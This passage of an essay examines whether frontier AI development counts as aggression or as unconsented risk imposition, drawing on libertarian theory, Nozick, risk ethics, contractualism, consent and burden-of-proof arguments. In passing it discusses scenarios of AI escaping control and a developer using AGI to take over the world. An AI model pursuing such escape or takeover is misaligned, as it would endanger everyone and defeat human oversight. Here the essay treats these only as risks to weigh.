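Zwolinski argues that a rule against aggression permits either all risks or none, depending on whether aggression requires actual injury. He borrows an example from the economist David Friedman. A man puts one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger's head and pulls the trigger, but the gun does not fire. If aggression requires actual injury, he has done nothing that anyone may forcibly prevent, and he may try again with five bullets. If imposing a risk counts as aggression, he is an aggressor, but so is everyone who drives a car, because any driver might have a heart attack at the wheel.

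Most people avoid this choice by asking how likely the injury is, how bad it would be, how much the activity matters, and whether there is a safer way to do it. Zwolinski points out that an absolute ban on aggression gives these considerations no weight.

Rothbard can explain why ordinary Russian roulette is wrong, because pointing a gun at someone is the sort of overt act that he allowed people to resist. But suppose the stranger is asleep, so she feels no fear, and the man hopes the gun will not fire, so he does not intend to kill her. Barnett's test requires an intention to commit a crime, so it is hard to see how it would cover him. This matters for AI because a developer who risks other people's lives usually hopes that nothing will go wrong.

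Rothbard had a serious reason for making people wait before acting against a suspected attacker. When the law lets them act sooner, they are safer from attackers but more exposed to frightened neighbours who have made a mistake. A halt to AI creates a similar risk for developers, who may lose their businesses over a danger that was never real. Rothbard also argued that risk is subjective, so nobody can compare one person's risk with another's or reduce the total. That is not believable, because a revolver with five bullets in it is more dangerous than a revolver with one, whatever the man holding it feels.

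Pollution raises the same difficulty, because small amounts of nearly everything cross other people's boundaries. According to *At Some Point It Would Be Nice If Rothbard's Critics Actually Read* (Consulting by RPM, 2015), Friedman and the economist Steven Landsburg argued that strict property rights would let your neighbour forbid you to use any electronic device. Rothbard answered that radio waves are not an invasion unless someone proves that they do harm, because nobody can sense them and they do not interfere with anyone's use of her land. An article from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) defends this answer as following from principles he had already worked out. The economics site Econlib describes a case that is harder for Rothbard to answer, in which a person breathes carbon dioxide onto his neighbours and a factory emits gases onto them. If each says that the amount is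 reasonable, Rothbard's principle cannot decide between them.

Libertarians have tried to solve this problem in several ways. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, Friedman concluded that simple statements of libertarian rights cannot settle such cases, and he mostly defends libertarian policies by their consequences. The philosopher Peter Railton, who is not a libertarian, argued in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985) that natural property rights would forbid a huge range of ordinary activity if we treated them as strict boundaries. Defenders of these rights can relax the boundaries to permit useful risks, but then they have to weigh benefits, which the boundaries were meant to make unnecessary.

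Zwolinski keeps the non-aggression principle as a strong presumption. In *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, a critical reply to Zwolinski, Smith quotes him as explaining that he objects to it only as the "sole and absolute criterion" of justice. Lester argues that both allowing and prohibiting pollution aggress against somebody, so we should look for the rule that aggresses least. Under any of these three libertarian views, the size of the danger from AI matters, and a developer cannot settle the argument by saying that he has not physically attacked anyone.

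### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

The most careful libertarian treatment of risk is by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He first considered a rule under which an action violates a person's rights if the probability that it harms that person, multiplied by the size of the harm, equals or exceeds a fixed threshold.

Nozick saw that libertarians cannot easily use this formula, because they think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. The loss of the penny is certain, so T can be no more than a penny's worth of harm. Suppose a death is as bad as losing ten million dollars, or a billion pennies. Then a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is as serious as stealing a penny from her, and much ordinary driving violates people's rights. If we raise T to permit driving, we also permit small thefts. Nozick said it was difficult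 to imagine a principled way for believers in natural rights to draw the line.

He then set out three things that a society might do about a risky action.

1. It can forbid the action and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt.
2. It can allow the action if the person compensates anyone who does get hurt.
3. It can allow the action if he compensates everyone who was exposed to the risk.

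The second policy is the easiest to run, but it works badly for death, because nobody can compensate the dead. It works even worse for a disaster that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The third policy would be fairer, although Nozick thought that measuring every risk and making every payment would be enormously expensive. If an AI company owed each of the eight billion people on Earth $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, it would owe $80 billion. At the same rate, a 1 percent chance would cost it $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year.

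Nozick also discussed the legal scholar Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death. Drivers, for example, accept danger from other drivers in return for being allowed to drive. Nozick thought this was roughly fair, though not to children who die before they can impose any risks of their own. This exchange suits frontier AI badly, because a farmer in Malawi can't use the right to train a billion-dollar model.

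In some cases, Nozick thought, people may forbid a risky action but must compensate the person they stop. His example was a driver with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Other people may be safer if he doesn't drive, but he is much worse off without a car in a society that depends on them. Nozick held that people who gain security by forbidding him to do something almost everyone does must make up for his disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, and people who live near a factory owe nothing to a manufacturer they forbid to use an efficient but very dangerous process.

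Training a frontier model looks more like the dangerous process than like driving, because only a few companies do it and a person who never trains one can live a normal life. If it is dangerous enough, Nozick's principle would let people forbid it without paying the companies for their lost profits. But the people who forbid it might owe compensation to others. If a government enforced the halt by stopping a university student from using harmless computers, she could say that she had lost an ordinary activity for other people's safety.

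The weakness in this solution is that every action fits many descriptions. The same work can be called "training a system that might escape control", which is rare and alarming, or "writing software", which millions of people do. Nozick admitted that his principle depends heavily on how we classify actions. He also left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to a moral catastrophe, which campaigners for a pause think is at stake.

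### Is deploying AGI an act of aggression?

Some opponents of AI accept the libertarian standard and try to meet it. One attempt is *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a spring 2023 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. The essay's argument has three steps.

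1. Building AGI probably brings a real risk of human extinction, and most people would count that alone as aggression.
2. Even an AGI that does what its makers want could remake the world in ways that most people do not want.
3. So many people, and perhaps states with nuclear weapons, may take extreme measures to stop it.

For the first step, the author compares building AGI to drugging a short-sighted man in an alley and operating on his eyes without his consent. Even if the operation goes well, the surgeon has wronged him by taking away his choice. This is persuasive about surgery because cutting into someone's eye is a physical invasion whatever the result. But a company that trains an AI system has not yet touched anybody, so the comparison works only if imposing a risk is already aggression, which seems to make every driver an aggressor. The author could reply that only large risks count,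 but he would then need a threshold, which Nozick could not find.

The second step relies on a thought experiment. Someone is about to press a button that will release an AGI, and all eight billion people on Earth walk past one at a time, each with a gun and permission to shoot. The author guesses that the person at the button would be dead before the hundredth person walked past. That may be right, but it would show only that people objected, not that the person was attacking them. A book that persuades a whole country to abandon its religion also overrides things that people would kill to protect, and its author is not an aggressor. The third step is a prediction about how frightened people will behave, which does not by itself show that their fear would justify force.

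The essay moves between two claims. Its stated thesis is that the average person might view AGI as a hostile act, which could be true even if that person is mistaken. Later, the author says that if someone uses a powerful AGI to override other people's values by force, those people will feel it is aggression "and they will be right". That is correct, and Rothbard would agree, but it assumes that the builder will use force.

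Several replies disputed this assumption. One commenter said the argument would also apply to industrialisation, or to any technology that changes the world. He expected different companies to sell AGI that does what its customers want, so that no single builder would impose his values on everyone. The author answered that he mostly had in mind a system that improves so quickly that whoever controls it takes over the world. He added that an army of obedient AGIs, unlike human soldiers, could not mutiny. Another commenter thought the aggressor is whoever builds a robot army to enforce his values, and noted that we do not blame the Wright brothers for bombing raids. The author replied that people in AI already discuss controlling the future while they build the technology, so they cannot put off responsibility for how it will be used.

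The same commenter also reversed the charge, arguing that death is forced on people, so those who would stop a technology that might prevent it are the aggressors. This is no better than the original argument. Failing to receive a cure is not an attack, and a person who asks for a ban has not given anyone a disease. But it shows how easily both sides can describe a loss as violence when they use the word for things that don't involve force.

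The essay does make a good argument about a narrower case, in which a government or company is about to release a system in order to seize control of other people. That is aggression on any libertarian theory. A company training a model to sell subscriptions is not committing aggression, though it may be acting recklessly.

### Do opponents need to call it violence?

We already stop people from doing dangerous things that we don't call violent. A drunk driver who hits no one hasn't attacked anyone, but few people would think the police wronged him by taking his keys. Opponents of AI can make a similar argument about a danger that developers impose on others. They would have to show that the danger is large enough, but not that anyone has used force.

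Someone who holds the non-aggression principle as an absolute rule will reject this. Zwolinski, adapting a thought from the philosopher David Hume, asks them to imagine that they could prevent the destruction of the whole world by lightly scratching one person's finger. The absolute rule forbids the scratch. If that seems wrong, preventing a great enough disaster can justify some force against a person who has not used any. The example shows that the absolute rule is false, but not that a halt to AI is right, because a halt would impose far more on people than a scratch and an AI disaster is not certain.

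The claim that building AI is aggression can also lead to conclusions that peaceful campaigners reject. Rothbard held that the victim of an aggressor may use any force, including deadly force, until the authorities catch the aggressor. If training a frontier model is an attack on everyone, his theory allows anyone to respond with violence now, without waiting for a law. Huemer thinks that violent resistance is usually wrong because it tends to harm innocent people and fail. That is a reason not to try it, but it does not show that only governments may use violence.

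Elmore says she wants to stop AI only through elected governments, so she needs to explain why a legislature may halt a company by force when a group of worried citizens may not. The obvious explanation is that a fair public decision gives a government authority that private people lack. Huemer denies this, so a campaigner who relies on it must reject his third idea, even if she could have persuaded him that the danger justified a halt.

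## "Don't do things that could hurt me": risk without consent

Many opponents of frontier AI complain that AI companies are risking other people's lives without asking them, not that the companies are attacking anyone. The principle behind this complaint is "don't do things that could hurt me". Nobody follows this principle, even though it sounds indisputable. Someone driving to work could kill a cyclist, and someone frying an egg could burn down their block of flats.

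### What the phrase leaves out

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström asks us to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5, and notes that the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would be putting at risk.

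Whether the driver's jump is acceptable depends on the details. If he is alone in the car and the canal is empty, the jump is mostly his own business. If a passenger is bleeding to death and the hospital is on the other side, she may beg him to try it. If the chance of a crash is one in a billion, nobody will complain. A usable principle therefore has to account for who bears the risk, how large it is, who creates it, who gains from it, and whether those exposed to it have agreed.

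Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, group the people around an AI system by whether they decide about a risk, benefit from it or are exposed to it. A person can belong to more than one group. They worry most about people who are exposed and have no say, because those people depend on the goodwill of whoever decides. The head of an AI company belongs to all three groups, since a disaster that killed everyone would kill him too. A schoolteacher in Peru is exposed and may benefit, but has no say in the decision.

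The principle is that nobody may expose another person to a risk of serious harm without her consent, unless some further condition holds. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, in their survey *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012), explain why this condition is hard to specify. Without one, nearly everything we do is forbidden, which they call the problem of paralysis. The obvious condition is that the total benefits exceed the total harms, but then a few people may have to bear all the risk for everyone else's benefit. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* adds that this sort of calculation does not distinguish between a man who endangers himself for money and one who endangers somebody else for the same money.

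### Rights that sometimes give way

In *Imposing Risks* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined turning on her stove and, by a freak accident, killing her neighbour. She held both that she ought not to have caused the death and that she was permitted to turn on the stove. Critics reply that the two claims cannot both be true, since she caused the death by turning on the stove. The claims are easier to reconcile if the first is about what happened and the second is about what she had reason to expect.

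That distinction matters for risks that come to nothing. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists investigated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a report that Häggström quotes, they judged this very unlikely but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. The physicists did not know this at the time, so it does not show that they were entitled to run the test. Likewise, an AI company can't justify a reckless release by pointing out afterwards that no one died.

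The two obvious ways to avoid paralysis are to set a threshold below which risks violate nobody's rights, or to require compensation for people put at risk. Nozick had trouble with both, and *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* also finds serious practical problems with each. It concludes that a right against risk probably can't be defended unless somebody explains where the threshold lies.

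In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) holds that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that applies unless something overrides it. Exceptions must be common, or social life would be impossible. Hansson allows an exception when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Traffic can meet this condition. Lorries endanger a cyclist, but they also bring her food, and the same rules protect her and the drivers.

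In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson made the condition stricter. The person must actually accept the system by using its advantages, and she must have as much influence over her exposure to the risk as everyone in her position could have without destroying the benefits that justify it. If frontier AI cures diseases, it may well work to the Peruvian teacher's advantage. But it seems to fail the requirement about influence, because she has almost no influence over how much danger companies in California expose her to, and she could very likely have more without losing the cures.

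Hansson's approach puts the burden on whoever creates a risk, so a developer might object that it ignores his rights. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) weighs the rights of people exposed to a risk against the rights of people whose lives would be restricted if they could never impose one. This explains why we let a nervous teenager learn to drive. Like Nozick's principle, it helps an AI company less, because nobody needs to train a frontier model to live a normal life.

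### Risks that people exchange

The American legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a test that does not need a threshold. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he argued that a victim should recover damages when someone injures her through a nonreciprocal risk, one greater in degree and different in kind from the risks she imposes on him. If a plane falls on a farmhouse, the pilot owes the farmer damages because the farmer was doing nothing that endangered pilots. If two planes collide, each pilot has exposed the other to the same danger, and neither owes anything unless he flew more dangerously than pilots normally do.

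By this test, the large AI companies impose reciprocal risks on each other. If Google's next model could escape control, so could OpenAI's. But nearly everyone else bears this risk without imposing a comparable one on the companies, which was also the problem with Fried's exchange of normal risks. A company sometimes defends its work by saying that its rivals would otherwise build the same thing less carefully. This may answer an objection from those rivals, but a nurse, for example, can still object because she isn't building AI.

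Fletcher's test gives campaigners for a pause only part of the argument they need. He was asking who should pay after an accident, and he did not think the risk of planes crashing into farmhouses was a reason to ban flying. To argue from a nonreciprocal risk to a ban, campaigners must also show that compensation would be impossible or inadequate, which is true of extinction but not of most accidents that AI might cause.

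### What each person could accept in advance

Contractualists hold that an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply this to risk, they have to decide whether to consider people's objections before or after the outcome is known. The philosopher Johann Frick argued in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that we should ask what each person could accept beforehand, when she knows her chances but not what will happen to her. Philosophers call this *ex ante* contractualism.

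Frick illustrated the view with a virus that will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them.

1. The first vaccine will certainly save every child, but the virus will leave each of them with a paralysed leg.
2. The second vaccine gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of death.

If the government chooses the second, about 1,000 children will die. Frick thought it should still choose it, because it gives each individual child better prospects. Most parents would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of their child dying to spare the child a certain and permanent disability. An *ex post* contractualist focuses on the people who end up worst off, and so finds it hard to justify 1,000 deaths, however many disabilities the choice prevents.

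Korbinian Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualists should reject Frick's version and amend the *ex post* one. He also attacks Frick's view that identified victims have priority over unidentified ones. Frick thought that if the government knew in advance which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail, it could not use that vaccine, because those children would have no chance of surviving. But the same number of children die either way, so it seems the government could make the vaccine permissible by not finding out who they are.

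*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, which focuses on routine risks, notes that Frick's examples are large, one-off decisions. His theory therefore applies naturally to the launch of a very powerful AI system. A contractualist would ask whether each person's own prospects are better with the launch than without it. It would not be enough for shareholders to gain more than everyone else loses. But the theory's standard is what people could reasonably accept, which a launch could meet without anyone having asked them.

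### Is risk itself a harm?

Suppose a factory leaks a solvent into a village well. A woman drinks from it for a year, which doubles her chance of cancer, but she never gets cancer and never learns about the leak. Did the factory harm her?

In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued that exposing people to risk is itself a harm, because they have an interest in avoiding danger apart from their interest in avoiding injury. We would all rather drink from a clean well than from one that might be contaminated, and we would think a friend worse off if she had to drink from the second.

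Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, argued in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995) that exposure to a risk is not in itself a harm. If the solvent didn't start a tumour, the woman is as healthy as before, and the doubled chance mostly reflects how little anyone knew about what was happening inside her body.

John Oberdiek's *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) argues that imposing a risk on someone takes away safe options and so reduces her autonomy, even if she is never harmed, much as laying traps on the paths she might take would. Even if she avoids every trap, she had fewer safe paths to choose from. This is persuasive when the traps are really there. It is harder to say that villagers lost a safe option if their well looked dangerous at the time but was never contaminated.

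Thomas Rowe made a general objection to such accounts in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* (2022). A harm has to interfere with somebody's interests, and he argued that a probability cannot do this, whether it measures our ignorance or a real tendency in the world. In *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017), Adriana Placani defended the narrower claim that someone who intentionally puts another person at risk without her consent can treat her as if she did not count, and so set back her interest in being treated with dignity.

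Rowe's objection seems right about physical interests, and it applies to AI. Once a company has trained a model, it may already be settled whether the model has tendencies that would lead it to turn on people. A 1 percent chance of disaster would then describe what the company knows about the model. If the model is harmless, nobody's health or property is any worse. Placani may still be right that the company insulted people by gambling with their lives.

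This dispute matters less to lawmakers, though. Mill's principle lets society use force to *prevent* harm, and a law against drunk driving does that whether or not risk is itself a harm. Douglas and colleagues add that reckless driving may wrong people without harming them. The dispute matters more in a claim for damages, where the claimant has to show that she has lost something, and to anyone who reads Feinberg's definition strictly, because it requires an actual setback.

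### One in a million and one in a hundred

Suppose a company adds a chemical to the world's drinking water that slightly improves everyone's teeth and gives each of 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 8 billion divided by a million, or 8,000. If these risks are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300.

Now suppose that another company trains a model with a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people and a 99 percent chance of killing nobody. The expected number of deaths is 80 million. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many think the chance of extinction from future AI is around 10 percent, which would mean 800 million expected deaths.

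Road deaths help show how large these risks are for one person. According to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), a bulletin from the US road safety agency NHTSA, crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in 2025. With about 340 million residents, that is one death for every 9,300 people. A one-in-a-million risk is therefore about what an American faces from traffic in three and a half days. A single launch with a 1 percent risk would expose each person to as much danger as about 93 years of traffic.

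Häggström considers a case between these two, a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Here too the expected number of deaths is 8,000, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't think this settles whether releasing the model is wrong, because multiplying tiny chances by enormous losses leads to strange results. If we include the 10 quadrillion people who might live on Earth in the future, the expected loss is 10 billion lives. By that reasoning we could hardly justify crossing the street, since there is a minute chance that an accident there would set off a chain of events ending in a world war.

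A 1 percent chance is not tiny in this sense. We plan for such chances when we buy fire insurance or decide whether to board a plane, so a person who distrusts arguments about one-in-a-trillion catastrophes can still take a 1 percent chance seriously. The theories of risk differ in how they treat it.

| Account | Chemical: one in a million for each person | Model: 1 percent chance of extinction | Is the difference one of kind? |
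|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits | Allowed if better teeth outweigh 8,000 deaths | Allowed if the benefits outweigh 80 million expected deaths | No, only of size |
| A right with a threshold | Probably below the threshold | Probably above it | Yes, if someone can justify the threshold |
| Hansson | Allowed within a fair system that people can influence | Very hard to fit into such a system | Yes, but because of fairness, not size |
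| Fletcher | The company owes the victims' families | Nobody is left to pay or be paid | Yes, because compensation fails |
| Oberdiek | Slightly reduces everyone's safe options | Greatly reduces them | No, only of size |
| Frick | Each person might accept it for a modest benefit | Each person would need a very large benefit | No, only of size |

Frick's result for the chemical is uncomfortable because better teeth are not worth 8,000 deaths. Each person might still accept the chemical, since most people run a one-in-a-million risk for small conveniences. Frick did not think contractualism was the whole of morality, so he could object to the number of deaths on other grounds. *Ex post* contractualists can easily condemn the chemical, since thousands of people will certainly die from it, but they have trouble with a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The model will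 almost certainly have no victims, so a simple *ex post* view gives them less reason to object to it, even though the expected number of deaths is the same.

None of the accounts in the table directly explains why it would be worse for everyone to die together than for the same number of people to die over several centuries. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed 99 percent, because it would also end human history. Häggström has some sympathy with this argument but now considers it an impractical detour. He asks why we should argue about people a million years from now when AI threatens to kill us and everyone we love. His point also strengthens the individual's complaint, because a mother who faces a 1 percent chance of dying along with her children and everyone who might remember them has more to object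 to than if only she were at risk.

Hayenhjelm's proposal in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* separates the cases more sharply. She argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that no one could realistically repair. A society can recover from a burst dam or a bad medicine, but not from extinction. The proposal is also practical, because we can often tell that a loss would be irreparable even when we have no idea how likely it is. But it needs some limit, because a single cyclist's death is irreparable too, and a principle that covered every death would forbid driving. Restricting it to losses that no community could recover from would still treat extinction as special, but would protect individuals much less.

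Anyone who accepts a large risk has to say how often they would accept it. Häggström describes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's idea of a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2 percent, because he thought AI might save humanity from other dangers. His figure was for AI development as a whole, so all the companies would have to share it. If every company instead accepted a 2 percent risk for each new model, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49 percent (0.98^35).

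### Russian roulette or surgery?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks) is like risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. Comparing AI companies to a man playing Russian roulette with strangers leaves out what the strangers could gain.

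Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. With a 90 percent chance of extinction, for example, the average is still 140 years. The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

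This is awkward for *ex ante* contractualists, because if life expectancy measures what each person has reason to accept, they may have to permit a launch that will probably kill everyone. They can reply that people reasonably care about more than their life expectancy. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot, and his later models allow for such caution. He also considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for another paper, though people with children may want to include those generations.

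*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence may not help a species survive in the long run, so even a well-behaved artificial version needs a better justification than "we can, therefore we should". That is a reason to doubt that the benefits of AI are certain, but it doesn't show that they are small, since a species can be better at both curing cancer and building bombs.

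The surgery comparison has a more basic problem, which is consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would add years to her life, and one patient who is desperate for surgery can't order it for the whole ward. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, so people have good reasons to disagree about timing. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, that Bostrom "says not a word about consent".

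### Who has consented?

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient understands the treatment and can refuse it. Häggström admits that this does not transfer well to technologies that affect everyone. If each person can veto a project, almost no large projects will go ahead. If people can't veto it, Hansson thinks we should not call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

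John Locke argued in 1689 that a person tacitly consents to a government by enjoying what it protects, even by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that this was like saying a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship he was carried onto asleep, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Tacit consent means something only if people can refuse without extreme hardship, and someone who dislikes the risk from frontier AI cannot go anywhere to escape it.

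A newer version of Locke's argument is that we consent to AI by using it. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and nobody forced most of them to sign up. The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel rejected this argument in 2024. She wrote that many users do not know how the systems harm society, that some use them because they fear falling behind at work, and that using a chatbot does not mean agreeing to the larger project of building AGI.

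Her first two reasons apply too widely. Most people don't know how their phones are made, and many would lose their jobs without one, but we usually think they chose to buy them. Her last reason is much better. Suppose a baker spends his profits on keeping tigers in a yard with a low fence. His customers have agreed to buy bread, and perhaps to the ordinary risks of eating it, but not to the tigers. Even if they had, they could not agree on behalf of the neighbours. Similarly, ChatGPT's users cannot consent on behalf of the roughly seven in eight people in the world who are not among its monthly users.

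An AI company can answer that the research that makes chatbots useful also brings more dangerous systems closer, and that users' subscriptions help pay for both. Hansson does count using a system's advantages as a way of accepting it, but he also requires that the system be fair and that the people exposed to it have influence, so use alone would not satisfy him. A person who uses AI every day can ask for a limit on stronger AI without hypocrisy, just as a motorist can ask for a speed limit.

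The campaign website *Do not accept* borrows the language of user agreements to list what AI companies have "signed you up for", beginning with "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control". Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. It quotes Altman's remark that, if he were not one of these people, he would wonder why they got to decide what happened to him. The complaint is weak against chatbots as such, because a company does not normally need the public's permission to sell a new product, but it is much stronger against a project whose leaders say it could kill everyone.

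If individuals cannot each give or refuse consent, governments might do it for them. Parliaments accept risks on their citizens' behalf when they license nuclear power stations or let lorries use the motorway. Häggström thinks collective consent to advanced AI would need elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. If a country has debated the danger and its legislature has chosen not to stop AI, defenders of the companies can cite that as some evidence of consent. Inaction by a legislature that has not yet considered the subject is not evidence of approval. The US Congress also has no authority to accept a risk of death on behalf of people in Peru.

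Some proposals would ask people more directly. Noema's article proposes a global public consultation, held mainly online through the AI platforms that people already use, because a worldwide citizens' assembly might take too long. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a randomly chosen council of citizens pick a few acceptable constitutions, documents that set out how AI models should behave. Companies would have to adopt one to win federal contracts. This would give Americans some influence over what models are like, but no say in whether to build stronger ones. The 2025 statement against superintelligence, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, does ask for that say, calling for a prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific agreement on safety.

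Häggström would settle for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. A majority vote is a reasonable way to make a decision that binds everyone, but it is not strictly consent. If 60 percent of people voted to accept a 1 percent chance of extinction, 3.2 billion people would still face a danger they had voted against. They would have had a say, which is more than they have now, but whether that is enough depends on how far a majority may risk a minority's lives.

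A consent rule also favours whatever happens by default when people do not agree. If going ahead requires a worldwide majority that never forms, a dying patient who would gladly take the risk loses her chance of a cure without having consented to that loss. The people who refuse the risk are not attacking her, but they owe her a better reason than their own lack of consent.

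## Who has to prove what, and what delay costs

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. In a criminal trial the prosecutor carries it, so a jury that can't work out what happened has to acquit. Nobody can yet show how dangerous the next few generations of frontier AI will be, so whichever side has to prove its case may well lose.

### Two default rules

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try out new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. He thought we could deal with most problems if they turned up. Most software, including email, has reached the public this way, without anyone first having to convince a regulator that it was safe.

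The opposite default is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That lets a government act early but does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. By contrast, trade law generally requires governments to have scientific evidence before they restrict imports on health grounds.

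American drug law moved towards the strong version. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it if the agency did not object in time. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used this power to hold up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. Congress tightened the law in 1962. Since then, a company has also had to show that a drug works, and it cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

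Delay can harm people too. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half, although other economists attributed part of the fall to other causes. Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. We can't blame the ban for all those deaths, because no vaccine had been licensed even fifteen years after it ended. People who die waiting for a drug are easy to overlook, since nobody can tell which of them it would have saved.

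Which default is better depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a technology brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *H* if it is dangerous, that the chance of its being dangerous is *p*, and that holding it back brings neither. Going ahead is better on average when

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*, or *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If a new shampoo could do about as much harm as good, a company should sell it unless it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a new dam could do 99 times as much harm as good, engineers should build it only if the chance of disaster is below 1 percent. So it makes sense to ask the shampoo's critics to show that it is dangerous, and the dam's engineers to show that it is safe. Thierer has allowed exceptions to his rule for irreversible or catastrophic harms. He and a campaigner for a pause could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether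 frontier AI is more like the shampoo or the dam.

### Precaution about precautions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle defeats itself. If it forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids building a nuclear power station, but it also forbids banning one, because we might burn more coal instead. He thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

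After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to use less heating in very cold weather, and that this caused more deaths than the accident itself.

Sunstein's objection leaves room for some precautions. He defended special precautions against catastrophes, as long as people consider their downsides. The philosopher Daniel Steel argued in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that we should reject a precaution only if the version of the principle that supports it also forbids it. A pause in frontier AI passes Steel's test if it would not expose us to a danger comparable to the one it is meant to prevent. It might fail if we need advanced AI to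 survive something else, such as an engineered plague.

The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, doubts that legislators make these comparisons well. He argues that since the printing press, people have marveled at inventions, then feared them, then passed laws about them. The laws tend to suit large companies, which have the most to gain from shaping them, and officials are slow to update them. He would rather leave most new technology to the ordinary law of injuries, contracts and crime, which judges can apply case by case.

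This works well for a chatbot that gives somebody bad medical advice, because the victim can sue and other companies will learn from the verdict. Like Rothbard's lawsuits, it does nothing about a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. Dickinson's warning about large companies is more troubling for campaigners, because a cap on training would also stop newcomers from overtaking today's leaders.

### Should developers have to prove safety?

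In the 2023 dialogue that Elmore and colleagues published, Miles warned that people might take "Pause AI" to include narrow, task-specific systems that could save many lives. Elmore answered that she did mean to pause development and deployment. She said she wanted to get out of a "bizarre situation" in which critics have to prove that AI is dangerous, when developers should have to prove that it is safe.

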